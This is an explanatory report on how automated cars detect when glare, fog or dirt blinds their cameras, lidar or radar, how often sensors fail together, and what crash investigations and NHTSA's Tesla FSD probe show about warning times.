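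The lead is a difference in severity, not in time. Fog may thicken over minutes, but a car that rounds a bend into a low sun can go from no glare to severe glare within a few frames. The result also provides little evidence about saturation. The detector never lost a fifth of its accuracy, even at the strongest simulated glare and exposure errors, so the monitor had no failure to predict. It raised an alarm anyway, as it did for all 12 kinds of damage. Some of those alarms might be justified, since flare can hide one pedestrian without lowering average accuracy much, but the experiment can't show which.

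The network also marks the unreliable parts of each picture. The software rates each detected object by averaging the unreliability inside its box and subtracting the result from 1. A missed pedestrian has no box to rate, so the vehicle has to use the marked area, for instance by treating that part of the road as unknown.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, use the detector's internal features instead of estimating separate severities. They trained a small extra network to group images by type of damage, regardless of what the images show. The monitor measures how far each new image lies from the average of the clean ones. Because it doesn't depend on the detector's output, it also works on images in which the detector finds nothing.

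With one detector, a damaged image received a worse score than a clean one 89 percent of the time for the mildest artificial damage and 97 percent for the strongest, where chance is 50 percent. Scores based on a detector's own confidence or uncertainty reached at most 55 percent for the mildest damage and 78 percent for the strongest.

Real weather was harder, with results from 64 to 97 percent depending on the images and whether the training had included artificial weather. These tests covered fog, rain and snow, but neither they nor Aher's real-weather test covered glare. Becker and colleagues note that their score measures how unusual an image is, not whether the detector is wrong, so the detector may cope with a damaged image or fail on a clean one.

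### Comparing sensors, maps and successive frames

If the radar tracks a car 60 metres ahead and the camera reports an empty road, the software needs a third sensor or one of the checks on the data themselves to determine which is wrong. Two sensors can also agree and both be wrong, as when a camera and a lidar both miss the same car in dense fog.

Comparing positions can also fail to reveal a weakened sensor. In tests by Stowe and colleagues, the coatings affected the strength of radar echoes more than the positions the radars measured. A radar in that condition would place a large car correctly but might miss an object with a fainter echo.

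A detailed map can be used to check a vehicle's sensor even if it has only one. If the map shows a road sign 80 metres ahead and the camera does not find it, the camera may be blinded, but a lorry may be hiding the sign or a road crew may have removed it. Finding the sign confirms only that the camera works in that direction. The check is impossible on a stretch of road without landmarks.

Comparing successive frames can also reveal a blinded sensor. If five tracked cars vanish in the same frame, the sensor is the likely cause. Gradual changes, such as a film of dust on the lens, are harder to notice this way because each frame looks almost like the one before. Persistent glare can instead produce a false object, which Tsai warns may survive filtering over time and end up in the training data as a real one.

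A monitor needs several kinds of check because tests of image quality can miss frozen data. In the toolkit from Possenti and colleagues, a failed camera keeps sending its last good frame, which may be sharp and well exposed enough to pass every such test. The software has to compare timestamps or successive frames to detect that the frame is old.

*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a ground robot that combines several of these comparisons in underground tunnels. For each lidar scan, its software calculates 12 numbers, including the number, density and intensity of the points, the age of the scan, and the distance between the lidar and radar estimates of the robot's position. A neural network learned to reproduce sequences of these numbers from normal operation, so its training needed no examples of failure. If it reproduces a new sequence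 badly, the software treats the lidar as unreliable and uses radar to estimate the position.

The researchers filled the tunnels with artificial smoke. In one run the lidar data deteriorated gradually, and in another the lidar stopped delivering scans. The robot switched to radar both times. There was no independent record of its true position, however, so the researchers judged the smoke results by how closely they agreed with the radar estimate, which the robot was already using.

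The design would also be slow for a car. The network examines 100 scans at a time, or 20 seconds of data at the robot's five scans per second. The software then averages the latest 50 error values, which cover another 10 seconds, enough time for a car at 30 metres per second to travel 300 metres. A separate rule reacts when the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old, but the car travels 45 metres in that time.

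### Why most alarms can be false

Every monitor needs a threshold, and engineers often choose it from clean data. Mukherjee and colleagues set theirs so that 1 percent of normal sequences would exceed it before averaging. Becker and colleagues also start from an acceptable rate of false alarms on clean images.

Because blindness is rare, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1 percent can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is blind, and the monitor catches 95 percent of the blind frames and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clear ones. In a million frames, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 blind frames and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 clear ones, so about 91 percent of its 10,940 alarms would be false. At 30 frames per second, the car would receive a false alarm roughly every three seconds.

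The monitor can be equally accurate and much more useful when blindness is common:

| Share of frames that are blind | Correct alarms per million frames | False alarms per million frames | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

Engineers can make the monitor more sensitive when glare is likely. A car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading. Skoglund and colleagues include both angles of the sun's position in a machine-readable description of an operating domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A car could use the same angles to predict glare.

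Requiring several alarms in a row also helps by removing brief false alarms, and requiring three delays the response by only a tenth of a second. The rule leaves persistent false alarms, because a white lorry that fools the monitor in one frame will probably fool it in the next hundred. Three false alarms in a row will therefore be more common than the rate of about once in a million clear frames expected if the errors were independent.

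The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the vehicle responds. Briefly reducing a camera's reliability weight does little harm if lidar and radar are working. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, so the system should require much stronger evidence before doing it.

### What the vehicle can do

Aher proposes that when the health score falls below 0.9, the car could keep a longer distance, do less by itself or check its camera against other sensors. Below 0.6, it could alert the driver, ask the driver to take over or stop safely. Tesla's cars have software that detects poor visibility and warns the driver.

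Slowing down works because a slower car needs less distance to stop. Suppose the software takes half a second to react and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the sensors reliably detect a stationary car at 150 metres, the car can travel at about 130 kilometres per hour and still stop in time. If glare shortens that distance to 40 metres, the safe speed falls to about 64 kilometres per hour. To choose the speed, the software needs an estimate of the remaining range, but most of the monitors described here give only a health score or an alarm. Sudden braking is also risky, especially if the sun has dazzled the driver behind.

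A vehicle with several sensors can instead ignore the blinded one. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026) tested this on a robot that estimates its position from a camera, lidar and other sensors. When the robot entered smoke, its image-quality score fell below a set threshold at the 10-metre mark, and the software replaced the camera with radar. It brought the camera back at 53 metres, once the score had recovered. An existing system without such a check kept using the images and lost track of its position. A car that stops using its camera can't detect the colour of traffic lights, so the car may still have to slow down or stop.

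A warning relies on the driver, who may be dazzled by the same sun that blinded the sensor or, with Level 3 automation, may be looking away and need time to understand the situation.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, refusing to switch on or returning control to the driver. The system must also check its own performance. The regulation's example is confirming, after the vehicle starts, that the sensors have detected at least one object as far away as their declared range. The manufacturer chooses the method, and the approval authority assesses it.

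When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin at once. The car slows in its lane with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, a car that keeps its speed covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. Stopping at 4 metres per second squared takes another 160 metres. The car therefore needs some working view of the road for about half a kilometre after the request, which a fully blinded camera could not provide. The car could shorten the distance by slowing down immediately, or rely on another sensor.

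Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires driverless vehicles to recognise their own limits and, when they reach one, to stop by themselves in the safest possible place and switch on their hazard lights. In the United States, the NTSB's recommendation to restrict automated control to the conditions it was designed for is not binding.

### Tests of production cars

Stowe and colleagues tested how three production cars respond to a sensor degraded by lasting damage and dirt rather than glare. They placed panels in front of each car's radar and left its camera clear. The panels carried five materials, including asphalt, spruce needles and the filler used in body repairs, usually at three levels of severity. The cars then approached a soft dummy car at 25 miles per hour.

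Cars 2 and 3 warned the driver and braked in every test. Car 1 did neither in 6 of its 14 tests with coated panels. It failed with medium and heavy asphalt, both tested levels of steel-reinforced epoxy, and the heaviest coatings of filler and spruce needles.

The researchers repeated the test with the heaviest steel-reinforced epoxy to see whether Car 1 would detect the problem. After about three runs, or 15 minutes, the dashboard showed that emergency braking and cruise control were unavailable. A car driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would cover about six miles in that time without working emergency braking. Car 3 showed an error although its braking still worked, and Car 2 never showed one.

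Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, worked on all three cars in every test. A driver of Car 1 could therefore have followed traffic with no sign that the car would not brake for a stationary vehicle. Stowe and colleagues suggest that the system has more time to find and track a car it is following, and that the clear camera may have helped.

Manufacturers told the researchers that the driver is responsible for driving safely and that the car disables an assistance system when a check finds degraded performance. Car 1 disabled its system only after the function had failed. A monitor meant to find lasting damage may be designed to wait, because a brief loss of signal is usually harmless, but that delay would make it too slow to catch glare that lasts a few seconds.

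The researchers also put coated panels in front of the cameras of Cars 1 and 3 and drove at 35 miles per hour to test lane detection. Car 3 made fewer errors with the heaviest layer of shellac, a clear varnish, than with the thinner ones, possibly because the heaviest layer contained fewer air bubbles. A monitor that measured only how much of the lens was covered would have ranked these panels in the wrong order. Each car drove only once with each panel, so chance may explain some of the differences.

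Even without a panel, when its camera had a clear view, Car 1 failed to detect the dashed left lane line about 60 percent of the time. A missing lane line would therefore be a poor sign that this car's camera was blinded.

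## Whether cameras, lidar and radar fail at the same time

The case for using several sensors depends on lidar and radar continuing to work when glare or darkness blinds the camera. Suppose a camera and a lidar are each blind 1 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are blind at once 0.01 percent of the time, or 36 seconds in 100 hours. If the lidar is also blind during a tenth of the camera's blind periods, both are blind 0.1 percent of the time, or six minutes in 100 hours. Testing each sensor separately can't distinguish these cases, because each is blind 1 percent of the time in both.

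### How little correlation matters

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two subsystems that each fail with a small probability p:

chance that both fail ≈ ρ × p + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. In the second case above, ρ is only about 0.09.

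In the earlier calculation for Mobileye's two subsystems, unrelated misses coincided only once in 100 million hours. With a correlation of 0.01, the formula gives about one coincidence in a million hours. To keep most of the benefit, engineers would have to show that the correlation is no higher than about 0.0001. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this takes about as much data as testing the complete system, here at least 270 million hours.

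Mobileye's earlier paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), allows for some dependence between failures. It considers three subsystems that decide by majority, so the car misses an object when at least two of them do. If each subsystem fails with probability p, and any two fail together at most c times as often as unrelated subsystems would, the majority fails with a probability of at most 3 × c × p². When p is 1 percent, this upper limit is 0.03 percent for unrelated failures and 0.3 percent if c is 10, as in the second case above.

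The paper predicts that c will be small because sensors make different kinds of mistakes. In bad weather a camera may miss a car, while a lidar may report a false object. But car-park recordings by Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues showed that lidar also misses cars in fog.

### A joint risk analysis of camera and lidar

*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early systematic search for conditions that damage both camera and lidar data. The search used HAZOP, a safety engineering method in which analysts divide a system into parts and combine every property of each part with guide words such as "more", "less" and "no". For example, "more" light from a lamp or the sun can overexpose a camera image and saturate a lidar. Five experts found 136 lidar hazards this way and linked each to a known hazard for stereo cameras.

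The researchers then searched A2D2, a collection of drives recorded by Audi. Software flagged 3,455 of about 41,000 camera frames as overexposed, underexposed or obscured by particles such as spray. People checked the lidar points for each flagged frame and discarded 48 false alarms:

| Problem in the camera image | Frames | Lidar data undamaged | Slight damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
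| Overexposure | 2,690 | 92% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Particles | 623 | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| Underexposure | 94 | 45% | 40% | 15% |

In Audi's A2D2 dataset, overexposure almost never coincided with severely degraded lidar data. However, many of the overexposed frames showed a bright sky without the sun in view, so they are weak evidence about driving straight towards the sun. Most of the airborne particles were spray from cars on wet motorways, which removed lidar points from the road and from vehicles. The underexposed frames showed dark objects in daylight, because the dataset contains no night drives. Audi had also filtered the lidar data before publication, which may have removed some false points.

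In a dark laboratory, researchers placed objects about 2.5 metres from a low-cost car lidar. A retroreflector facing the lidar returned only a tenth as many points as a plain surface. Shining infrared lamps more than four times as strong as the laser at its wavelength on an object had no noticeable effect. When the lamps pointed at the lidar, it lost 43 percent of the points close to them, but only 9 percent of those on the board behind.

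A low sun may leave a gap in the lidar data in the direction where the camera image clips. The gap should be much smaller than the area that flare covers in the image. Volvo Cars, however, tells drivers in *Lidar detection and limitations* that the lidar works equally well on a sunny day and in complete darkness.

### Condition by condition

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging a set of sensors by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. The table does this for the conditions most relevant to saturation and loss of signal:

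| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Clipping, flare | Shorter range, possible gap towards the sun | Works | Zendel and colleagues: severe lidar damage in 4 of 2,690 overexposed camera frames |
| Night | Noise, missed objects | Works, but weak on dark surfaces | Works | Park, Kim and colleagues: camera detectors scored 12 to 21 percent, lidar detectors 35 to 38 |
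| Retroreflective signs and clothing | May clip in headlights | Missing and false points | Reflective coating has little effect | Zendel and colleagues: 90 percent of lidar points lost on a reflector |
| Fog | Low contrast | Missing and false points | Largely works | Bijelic and colleagues: lidar score fell from 57 to 25 percent, camera score did not fall |
| Heavy rain and spray | Drops on the lens, low contrast | Missing and false points | Weaker signal, false echoes | Zendel and colleagues: severe lidar damage in 29 percent of camera frames with particles |
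| Dust and smoke | Low contrast | False points, shorter range | Some false echoes | Mukherjee and colleagues: a robot's lidar failed in smoke and its radar took over |
| Dirt on the housing | Blocked or blurred view | Blocked beams | Weaker signal | Stowe and colleagues: one of three cars failed to brake in 6 of 14 tests with a coated radar |

Low sun and night mainly affect the camera, so lidar and radar help most in these conditions. Fog affects both cameras and lidar. Possenti and colleagues list rain, snow, airborne dust and dirt as affecting all three sensors. Dirt can reach several sensors at once, for example when a lorry throws up mud. Volvo Cars warns that the vehicle can't always detect when its lidar is blocked.

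K-Radar is one of a few collections of drives that let researchers examine all three sensors in bad weather. Park and colleagues sorted its 58 sequences by how much of the camera image the weather blocked. The image was clear in 21, partly blocked in 28 and completely blocked in 9. Their network that used only lidar and radar did much worse in the completely blocked sequences than in the clear ones, so weather that blocked the camera's view probably also weakened the other sensors. But the traffic also differed between sequences, and the same network scored highest in the partly blocked ones.

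Glare is harder to study with public data. The 2025 survey *All You Need for Object Detection* finds that few datasets document fog, snow or glare. V2X-Radar, which includes all three sensors, covers night, rain, fog and snow but not glare. *FogDrive* offers 132,996 simulated frames with camera, lidar and radar data, and repeats the same scenes in clear air and three densities of fog. Researchers could use it to count how often the sensors miss the same objects in each condition while traffic stays the same, but the result would depend on how well the simulator reproduces each sensor.

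### Objects that both camera and lidar miss

Camera and lidar detectors also miss many of the same objects in ordinary driving. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes drives and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Both detectors found 37.8 percent of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6 percent, only the lidar detector found 22.4 percent, and neither found 31.2 percent.

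The camera detector therefore missed 53.6 percent and the lidar detector 39.8 percent. If these misses were unrelated, both would miss 21.3 percent. The measured figure of 31.2 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. Distant objects are harder for both detectors, but distance explains only part of the overlap:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if unrelated | Both miss, measured |
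|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Small objects and objects partly hidden behind others probably account for much of the rest. Both detectors missed 46 percent of bicycles but only 23 percent of cars. The test also counts an object as missed if a detector places its box too far from the correct position, so the figures overstate how often the sensors recorded nothing.

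Cao and colleagues left out weather and light because these vary by scene and no dataset records the exposure of each object. Their figures therefore don't show what happens in glare. Glare should mostly add objects that only the camera misses, which would lower the correlation between sensor failures, while fog and spray should raise it.

### The weaknesses of radar

Radar works in most of the conditions in the table, but *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that it provides only coarse geometric information. On the test vehicle used to record Boreas, the collection of drives that Possenti and colleagues used, the radar separates directions 0.9 degrees apart and the lidar 0.2 degrees apart, while each camera pixel covers about 0.03 degrees. At 100 metres, these angles correspond to 1.6 metres, 35 centimetres and 6 centimetres. The radar measures distance in steps of about 6 centimetres, so it can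 separate a pedestrian from a car parked a few metres behind them. If the two are side by side at 100 metres, their echoes may merge.

Radar also produces false echoes, even in clear weather. A radio wave can bounce off a crash barrier, reach a car and return by the same route. The echo arrives late and from the wrong direction, so the radar shows a car beyond the barrier. Echoes from the road surface or rain can hide real objects, and signals from other radars add noise.

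Stationary objects are a particular problem for radar, and a simple radar can mistake a steel bridge for a car. Radar separates objects partly by speed, but a stopped lorry, a manhole cover and a bridge all approach a car travelling at 30 metres per second at that same speed. Software that ignores stationary echoes to avoid needless braking will also ignore the lorry. The "4D" radar in K-Radar also measures height, which helps to separate a lorry from a bridge above the road.

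A car with only cameras and a simple radar could therefore miss a stopped lorry in low sun, because glare hides the lorry from the camera and the software discards all stationary radar echoes. The two failures have different causes, but they coincide every time glare hides a stopped lorry. The radar's average failure rate would not show this overlap.

### Shared causes in software

Even if cameras, lidar and radar fail at different times, the software that combines their data can fail completely when only one of them does. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a system that merges all three into one channel has overlapping views but no independent alternative to that channel. BEVFusion, for example, detected nothing without lidar data even though its cameras still worked.

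Possenti and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps measuring. They give three cases in which this assumption can be wrong. Software faults can freeze or delay data before fusion. A sensor that has shifted out of position can appear to work normally while its measurements no longer match those of the others. Outside conditions can combine with wear, as when heat deforms a radar's casing, changes the direction of its beam and makes false echoes worse.

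Separate networks can also make the same mistakes if they learn from similar data. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 when they shared their training data, design and method of setting the initial weights, and still 0.58 when all three differed. Most of the reduction came from the different training data.

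The networks' errors coincided most when they were confident. Even for the most different pairs, the correlation was close to 1 in the eighth of images where the networks were most confident, compared with 0.27 in the eighth where they were least confident. The networks made few errors on the high-confidence images, so the estimate near 1 rests on few cases. Still, it suggests that agreement between two confident networks is weak evidence that both are right.

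In another experiment, five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation fell to about 0.25. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more than five viewing angles do.

In BMW's Personal Pilot L3, one channel plans the drive using all sensors together, while separate safety checks each use a single sensor channel, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). If two or more checks find a safety violation, the car switches to a fallback path, so a software error in one channel can't decide the outcome alone.

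Requiring two channels to agree before braking limits false alarms but makes the system more likely to miss an obstacle in glare. Suppose three channels each miss an obstacle 1 percent of the time, independently. The system fails when at least two miss it, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time. If glare blinds the camera, both other channels must detect the obstacle, and the system fails about 2 percent of the time. Braking when any single channel detects an obstacle would reduce that to 0.01 percent, but the car would also brake for every false radar echo.

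The computer can also be a shared cause of failure. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) finds that systems with a single control unit are more reliable overall, but systems with several withstand failures with a shared cause better.

### How to measure joint failure

The most useful measurement would take the objects that the camera misses because of glare and count how many the lidar and radar also miss. In ordinary driving, by Cao and colleagues' figures, the lidar detector missed 58 percent of the objects that the camera detector missed. Calculating this for glare would also require radar detections and a record of the sun's position and the camera's exposure for each object.

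This would take far less data than proving that a whole system is safe. By the rule Gottschalk and colleagues use, engineers who observe no failures in about 3/q trials can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below q. To show that lidar misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the objects that glare hides from the camera, they would need about 300 such objects, all detected by lidar. These would have to come from separate encounters, because successive frames of the same lorry are not independent.

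Knowing what was on the road is harder, because an object that both sensors missed may be missing from labels that people made using the same camera and lidar data. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate each sensor's reliability from Waymo's public data without a record of what was on the road. Their estimates were close but changed with the settings of their method.

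Engineers could avoid this problem on a test track by placing dummies and stopped vehicles at surveyed positions, driving towards them in low sun and recording which sensors detect each one. Waymo and other operators whose cars carry all three sensors could then use their own drives to estimate how often such glare occurs. Multiplying that frequency by the share of objects that all three sensors missed on the track would give the rate at which glare causes a car to miss an object entirely.

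## Whether warnings come in time: the record from crashes

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is the last backup when a sensor is blinded, whichever sensors the car has. This works only if the driver sees the danger, or is warned of it, early enough to brake. Most of the public evidence on this comes from crash investigations, which sometimes overturn the first explanation of what went wrong.

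### The white trailer at Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on hit a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, and the Tesla driver died. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against the bright sky.

Saturation could produce this failure by erasing the edge of the trailer, and the lighting is consistent with this explanation. The car was heading east in the late afternoon, so the sun was behind it and shone on the side of the trailer.

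In its 2017 report, the NTSB gave a different explanation for the lack of braking. The car had a camera and a radar, but Tesla had not designed its software to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path, so the collision warning did not sound and the emergency brakes did not engage. The two explanations are compatible. The sky may well have hidden the trailer, but a perfect image would probably not have changed the outcome.

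The NTSB blamed the crash on the lorry driver, who failed to give way, and on the Tesla driver's inattention, which it put down to overreliance on automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting a driver disengage for so long. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. It gave him several warnings to hold the wheel but none about the lorry. As a result of this investigation, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict automated control to the conditions they designed it for.

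A similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Again a lorry was crossing the road and Autopilot did not brake, but this time the sun had not yet risen, so this kind of failure does not require a bright sky.

### How much time a driver needs

NHTSA estimated that the lorry at Williston had been in view for at least seven seconds. Whether that was enough depends on the distance a car needs to stop:

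distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

US road designers assume that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, and hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 metres per second squared. At 29 metres per second (65 miles per hour), the car travels 72.5 metres before the driver brakes and another 60 metres while braking, or about 133 metres in all. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 4.6 seconds, so a driver needs a warning at least that long before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. At 74 miles per hour, the speed in the Williston crash, an attentive driver would have needed 4.9 seconds and could have stopped.

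With later warnings, the car hits the obstacle at these speeds:

| Warning, in seconds before the car would reach the obstacle | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | 104 km/h |
| 3 | 91 km/h |
| 3.5 | 75 km/h |
| 4 | 55 km/h |
| 4.5 | 19 km/h |
| 4.6 or more | No impact |

A 2.5-second warning is no better than none unless the driver can steer around the obstacle. Between 3 and 4.5 seconds, each extra half-second makes a large difference. The driver needs less margin if the obstacle is moving in the same direction. For a car ahead travelling steadily at 15 metres per second, a gap of 49 metres is enough.

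The table assumes that the driver brakes hard as soon as possible, but a driver who is told only that the camera cannot see has no reason to do so. Someone who takes the wheel and slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 283 metres, or a warning almost 10 seconds in advance. UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives the driver 10 seconds to take over.

### The Rimrock crash

The sun affected both the driver and the cameras of a Tesla Model Y in a fatal crash on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. According to the Arizona police account in Krisher (2024), *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, two vehicles collided and blocked the left lane just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023 (NHTSA dates the crash to the 28th). A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help with the traffic. The Tesla then hit the 4Runner and one of the two, a 71-year-old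 woman, who died at the scene.

The police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in his eyes. They said glare had also contributed to the first collision. The sun must have been only about two degrees above the horizon, given the date, time and place.

CarScoops describes a video from the Tesla that Bloomberg obtained. Direct sunlight hides the road ahead, but signs of trouble are visible: a car in the right lane slows down, vehicles stand on the right shoulder, and a bystander waves at the traffic. The Tesla veered left and then back towards the road before it hit the 4Runner. Its driver told the police in writing that by the time he saw the stopped cars, he "had no place to go to avoid them".

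NHTSA lists the crash among those with FSD on, but CarScoops points out that neither the police report nor the driver's statement mentions FSD. If it was on, sun glare blinded both the cameras and the driver who was meant to back them up, and only an early warning or automatic slowing could have helped. The case does not show that the cameras did worse than a person would have, because glare had already contributed to another collision on the same stretch of road.

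No court has ruled on the cause. The woman's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

### What NHTSA found in nine incidents

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was on. One was the Rimrock crash, and another injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA first described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. It later narrowed it to a failure to detect that the cameras were degraded and to warn the driver.

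In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (November 2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the measurements that would show whether warnings came in time. For each crash, Tesla had to report the number of visibility alerts during the drive, the time between the last alert and the crash, and whether the alerts were visual, visual with a sound, or not shown to the driver. The last category matters because a car may register a problem internally without alerting the driver. NHTSA's published summaries don't include these figures.

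On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars from model years 2016 to 2026. By then it had identified nine incidents, which involved one death and one injury, and it was examining six more recent ones. In the crashes it had reviewed, Tesla's software had not detected common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash.

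NHTSA does not say how many seconds "immediately" means. If it was 2.5 seconds or less, a driver with an average reaction time could not have started braking before the impact.

Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar conditions in which the driver got no warning or got one too late to react. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. These are confident errors, even where a late alert followed.

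Tesla introduced its degradation detection software when it began to rely on cameras alone in 2021. According to NHTSA, Tesla reported the Rimrock crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to this software the next day. In its own analysis, Tesla found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it.

That is modest support for the update. Even by Tesla's estimate, the update would have made no difference in six of the nine cases, and an earlier alert in the other three might not have prevented the crash. If the nine cases were a random sample of all such crashes, the true share that the update might affect could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated software, but in March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released it or to which cars.

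The nine incidents show that late or missing warnings happen on real roads, but they cannot show how often warnings work, because a timely warning that prevents a crash leaves no crash to investigate. Suppose FSD meets 1,000 dangerous patches of glare, warns in time at 991 and crashes at the other nine. Investigators would see the same nine crashes if it had met only nine patches and crashed at all of them.

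### The questions of July 2026

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to break the warning time into steps. For each condition that makes FSD hand control back, Tesla has to state:

- the time from when the fog, glare or dust first comes into view until the software recognises it
- the time from recognition until the software decides whether to stay on
- the time from the first detection until the driver gets an alert
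- the time from the alert until FSD switches off

These intervals show how much of the driver's available time the software uses. Suppose a car travelling at 29 metres per second enters glare 200 metres from a stopped vehicle. It would reach the vehicle in 6.9 seconds. The driver needs 4.6 of those seconds, which leaves the software 2.3 seconds to recognise the glare, decide and sound an alert. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or steers when FSD switches off, and which conditions the system cannot recognise.

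In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking at the road, as Tesla requires, may miss a silent message on a screen, and yellow usually signals less urgency than red. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers' ability to take over. The change came after the Rimrock crash, so it could not have contributed to it.

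Tesla may have had a defensible reason, since most visibility alarms may be false and drivers learn to ignore a chime that often sounds for nothing. NHTSA has asked Tesla to identify every change it has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and to say whether any of them caused the software to miss more real cases.

NHTSA has also asked for test results for two versions of the monitoring software, called the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. The names suggest that the second is the update begun in June 2024, but NHTSA does not say so. For each version, Tesla has to report the number of correct alarms, false alarms, blind cases without an alarm, and clear cases without an alarm. To show whether warnings come in time, these counts need to be read together with the intervals, because an alarm one second before impact can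 still count as correct.

In the letter, NHTSA links the "Radar Saves Us" document to changes in the degradation detection software and to the conditions in all nine incidents. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* infers from the document's name alone that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches situations cameras miss. Test results would be more informative, and NHTSA has asked for any that Tesla obtained in poor visibility before or after its 2021 move to cameras alone.

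The 2.5-second reaction time assumes a driver who is awake and watching. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether they imply that FSD can do more than it can. In one, Musk replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to a user who asked about texting while FSD drove. In another, he praised a video in which a driver makes espresso, leans back out of reach of the wheel and talks of taking a nap.

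On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility contributed. If the driver's account is right, he would not have seen a silent yellow message.

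### Tesla's answers so far

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline from 12 August to 23 September 2026 for eight of the 24 questions, because Tesla said it needed more time to find the material. These eight include the questions on photon counting, the "Radar Saves Us" document, the details of each crash and the tuning against false alarms. The August deadline still applied to the questions on the alert's colour and chime, the monitoring software and the warning intervals.

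Both dates have passed, but no answers from Tesla seem to have become public by early December, and NHTSA has announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. An engineering analysis is the last step before either outcome, according to Electrek.

The answers may not reveal much when they are published, because companies can send NHTSA a confidential version and a redacted one for the public. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about its Cybercab in another inquiry this autumn, and that the public version of the reply contained no information.

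On Tesla's earnings call in April 2026, Musk said the company "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the filings in NHTSA's investigation referred to older vehicles, according to MarketBeat. TTNews understood Tesla to mean that it had changed the cameras on older cars. MarketBeat's account would make the problem one of older hardware, while TTNews's would mean that Tesla had tried to repair it. The investigation includes model year 2026, so NHTSA has not accepted that newer cars are free of the problem.

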